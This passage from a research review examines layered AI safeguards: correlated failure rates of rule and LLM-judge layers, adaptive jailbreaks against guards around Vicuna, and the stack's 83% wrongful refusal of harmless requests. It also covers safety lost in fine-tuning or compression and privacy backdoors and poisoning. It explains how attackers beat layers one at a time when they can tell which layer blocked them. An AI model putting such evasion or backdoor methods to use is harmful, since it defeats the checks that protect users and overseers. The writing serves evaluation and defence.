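| Speech and music, generated | Thin: licensed training data | Thin: misspelt lyrics | Thin: watermarks |
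| Video, interpreted | Absent | Thin: refusal signals from text | Absent |
| Video, generated | Absent | Absent | Thin: watermarks |

The evidence on safeguards for text is strong, but much of it shows them failing. For video, nobody can say with much confidence how well safeguards work.

### The arithmetic of layers

Developers often use several safeguards at once because each is imperfect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that very high safety usually requires this, because no single technique is reliable enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they fail on exactly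 the same attacks, together they still miss 10%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the layers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both miss

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\, d_1 d_2, \qquad \text{where } d_i = \sqrt{m_i - m_i^2}$$

If two layers each miss 10%, their joint miss rate is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 2.8%.

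*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between layers of protection on 560 actions that an AI agent should never take, such as deleting a production database. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
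| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge still halved the misses, but it would have cut them by nearly nine tenths if the judges had failed independently. The measured rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between their failures. Yang also found that a layer's own accuracy is a poor predictor of how much it adds to the stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the judges in the stack already stopped every dangerous action that those rules newly caught.

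The good result for rules and judges probably won't hold everywhere. The developers had expanded the rules after seeing some of the test cases. On a set of actions outside what the rules usually cover, the rules missed 52.9%, and their failures overlapped more with the judges'. Yang's test also didn't include an adaptive attacker, who could write an action that no rule matches.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna, an old open-weight model, against adaptive attackers. One attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time against a guard model that classifies requests and replies. Another safeguard reduced the success rate to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time. A system with seven safeguards can therefore get most of its protection from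 one, and that one can be less effective against a different attack.

Layers that make mistakes independently catch more attacks together, but they also block more harmless requests. If two layers each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests, together they block 5% when they block the same requests and 9.75% when their mistakes are independent. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the full stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% expected from the separate measurements.

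An attacker who can tell which layer stopped them can also work on the layers one at a time, which takes far fewer tries. Suppose one attempt in 100 gets past each of two independent layers. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs 10,000 tries on average, while one who can beat one layer, keep the part that worked and then vary the rest needs about 200. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 study by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a set of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. An operator can make this harder by giving the same refusal message, after the same delay, whichever layer blocked the request.

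### What one kind of protection costs another

Training a model for a new job often weakens its safeguards, but how much depends on the method. Wang and Luan report an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models to play characters. SaRFT is a fine-tuning method designed to preserve safety. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model and training | Role-play | Safety | Resistance to jailbreaks |
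|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | 21.5 | 95.1 | 78.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.6 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| SaRFT | 26.4 | 93.6 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, before | 19.9 | 98.1 | 30.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.4 | 85.7 | 26.0 |
| SaRFT | 28.0 | 97.0 | 30.7 |

SaRFT scored a little over a point lower on role-play but avoided most of the loss of safety. The comparison uses the SaRFT developers' own set-up, so it may favor their method. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent conflict between usefulness and safety came from the ordinary fine-tuning method.

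Protecting a model against one attack may make another attack easier. Wang and Luan cite evidence that adversarial training can make a model easier to copy. Qi and colleagues describe a conflict between memory and privacy in AI agents, since an agent that remembers more about its user can be more helpful but has more to leak. They don't measure how large the conflict is.

The effects on fairness are less clear. In Agnihotri and colleagues' experiment, plain 4-bit rounding lowered Qwen3-4B's score on a social bias test from 42% to 39%, while AWQ raised it to 44%. Both differences are small for a test of 300 questions. In image generators, Han and colleagues describe fine-tuning that reduced gender and racial bias in pictures of people at work. The developer still has to decide what mix of people the pictures should show, and the model has to follow a user's request for someone in particular.

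Some protections seem to reduce output quality very little. Safe latent diffusion steers an image generator away from nudity and violence during generation, and its developers reported no loss of overall quality. But the music model trained on licensed recordings sounded worse than a commercial model from the same family, although the licensing may not have been the reason.

Huang and colleagues conclude from TrustGen that improving one property often affects others. That is plausible, but finished models differ in size, data and training, so comparing their scores can't show which difference caused which effect. Experiments that change one thing in one model, like the role-play comparison, are better evidence.

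### One problem or several?

Interactions between stages are the best argument for Wang and Luan's unified agenda. A privacy team that never tests poisoned models will underestimate leaks, and a safety team that tests only the uncompressed model may approve a model that stops refusing harmful requests once compressed. Wang and Luan want researchers to launch several attacks together or in sequence, include at least one attacker who knows the defences, and report the worst result alongside any loss of usefulness. They ran a chain of four attacks, from removing watermarks to recovering training data, but on a medical image classifier, not a generative model.

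Attacks with similar names can also work in opposite ways. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes privacy backdoors, which an attacker plants in a pretrained model to reveal which examples someone later uses to fine-tune it. The attacker makes CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, unusually bad at the targeted examples, so that fine-tuning on them causes a telltale improvement. With a language model, the attacker makes it memorise the targeted examples, and it then forgets those that the fine-tuning data leaves out. A defender who looked only for unusually high losses would find the backdoor in CLIP but miss the one in the language model.

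As the amount of clean data increased, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed stayed roughly constant for rare triggers in language models but grew for common words in image generators. Most image generators also have no refusal behavior for a developer to extend from text to images. Han and colleagues therefore treat the idea that a safeguard will carry over to a new kind of output as a hypothesis to test.

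A shared agenda makes more sense for testing than for defences. The same rules about adaptive attackers, number of attempts and false alarms apply to chatbots and video generators, and testers should recheck either system after each change to its weights or the layers around them. But claims about generated video require attacks on the video generator itself, not just a good score for refusing written requests.
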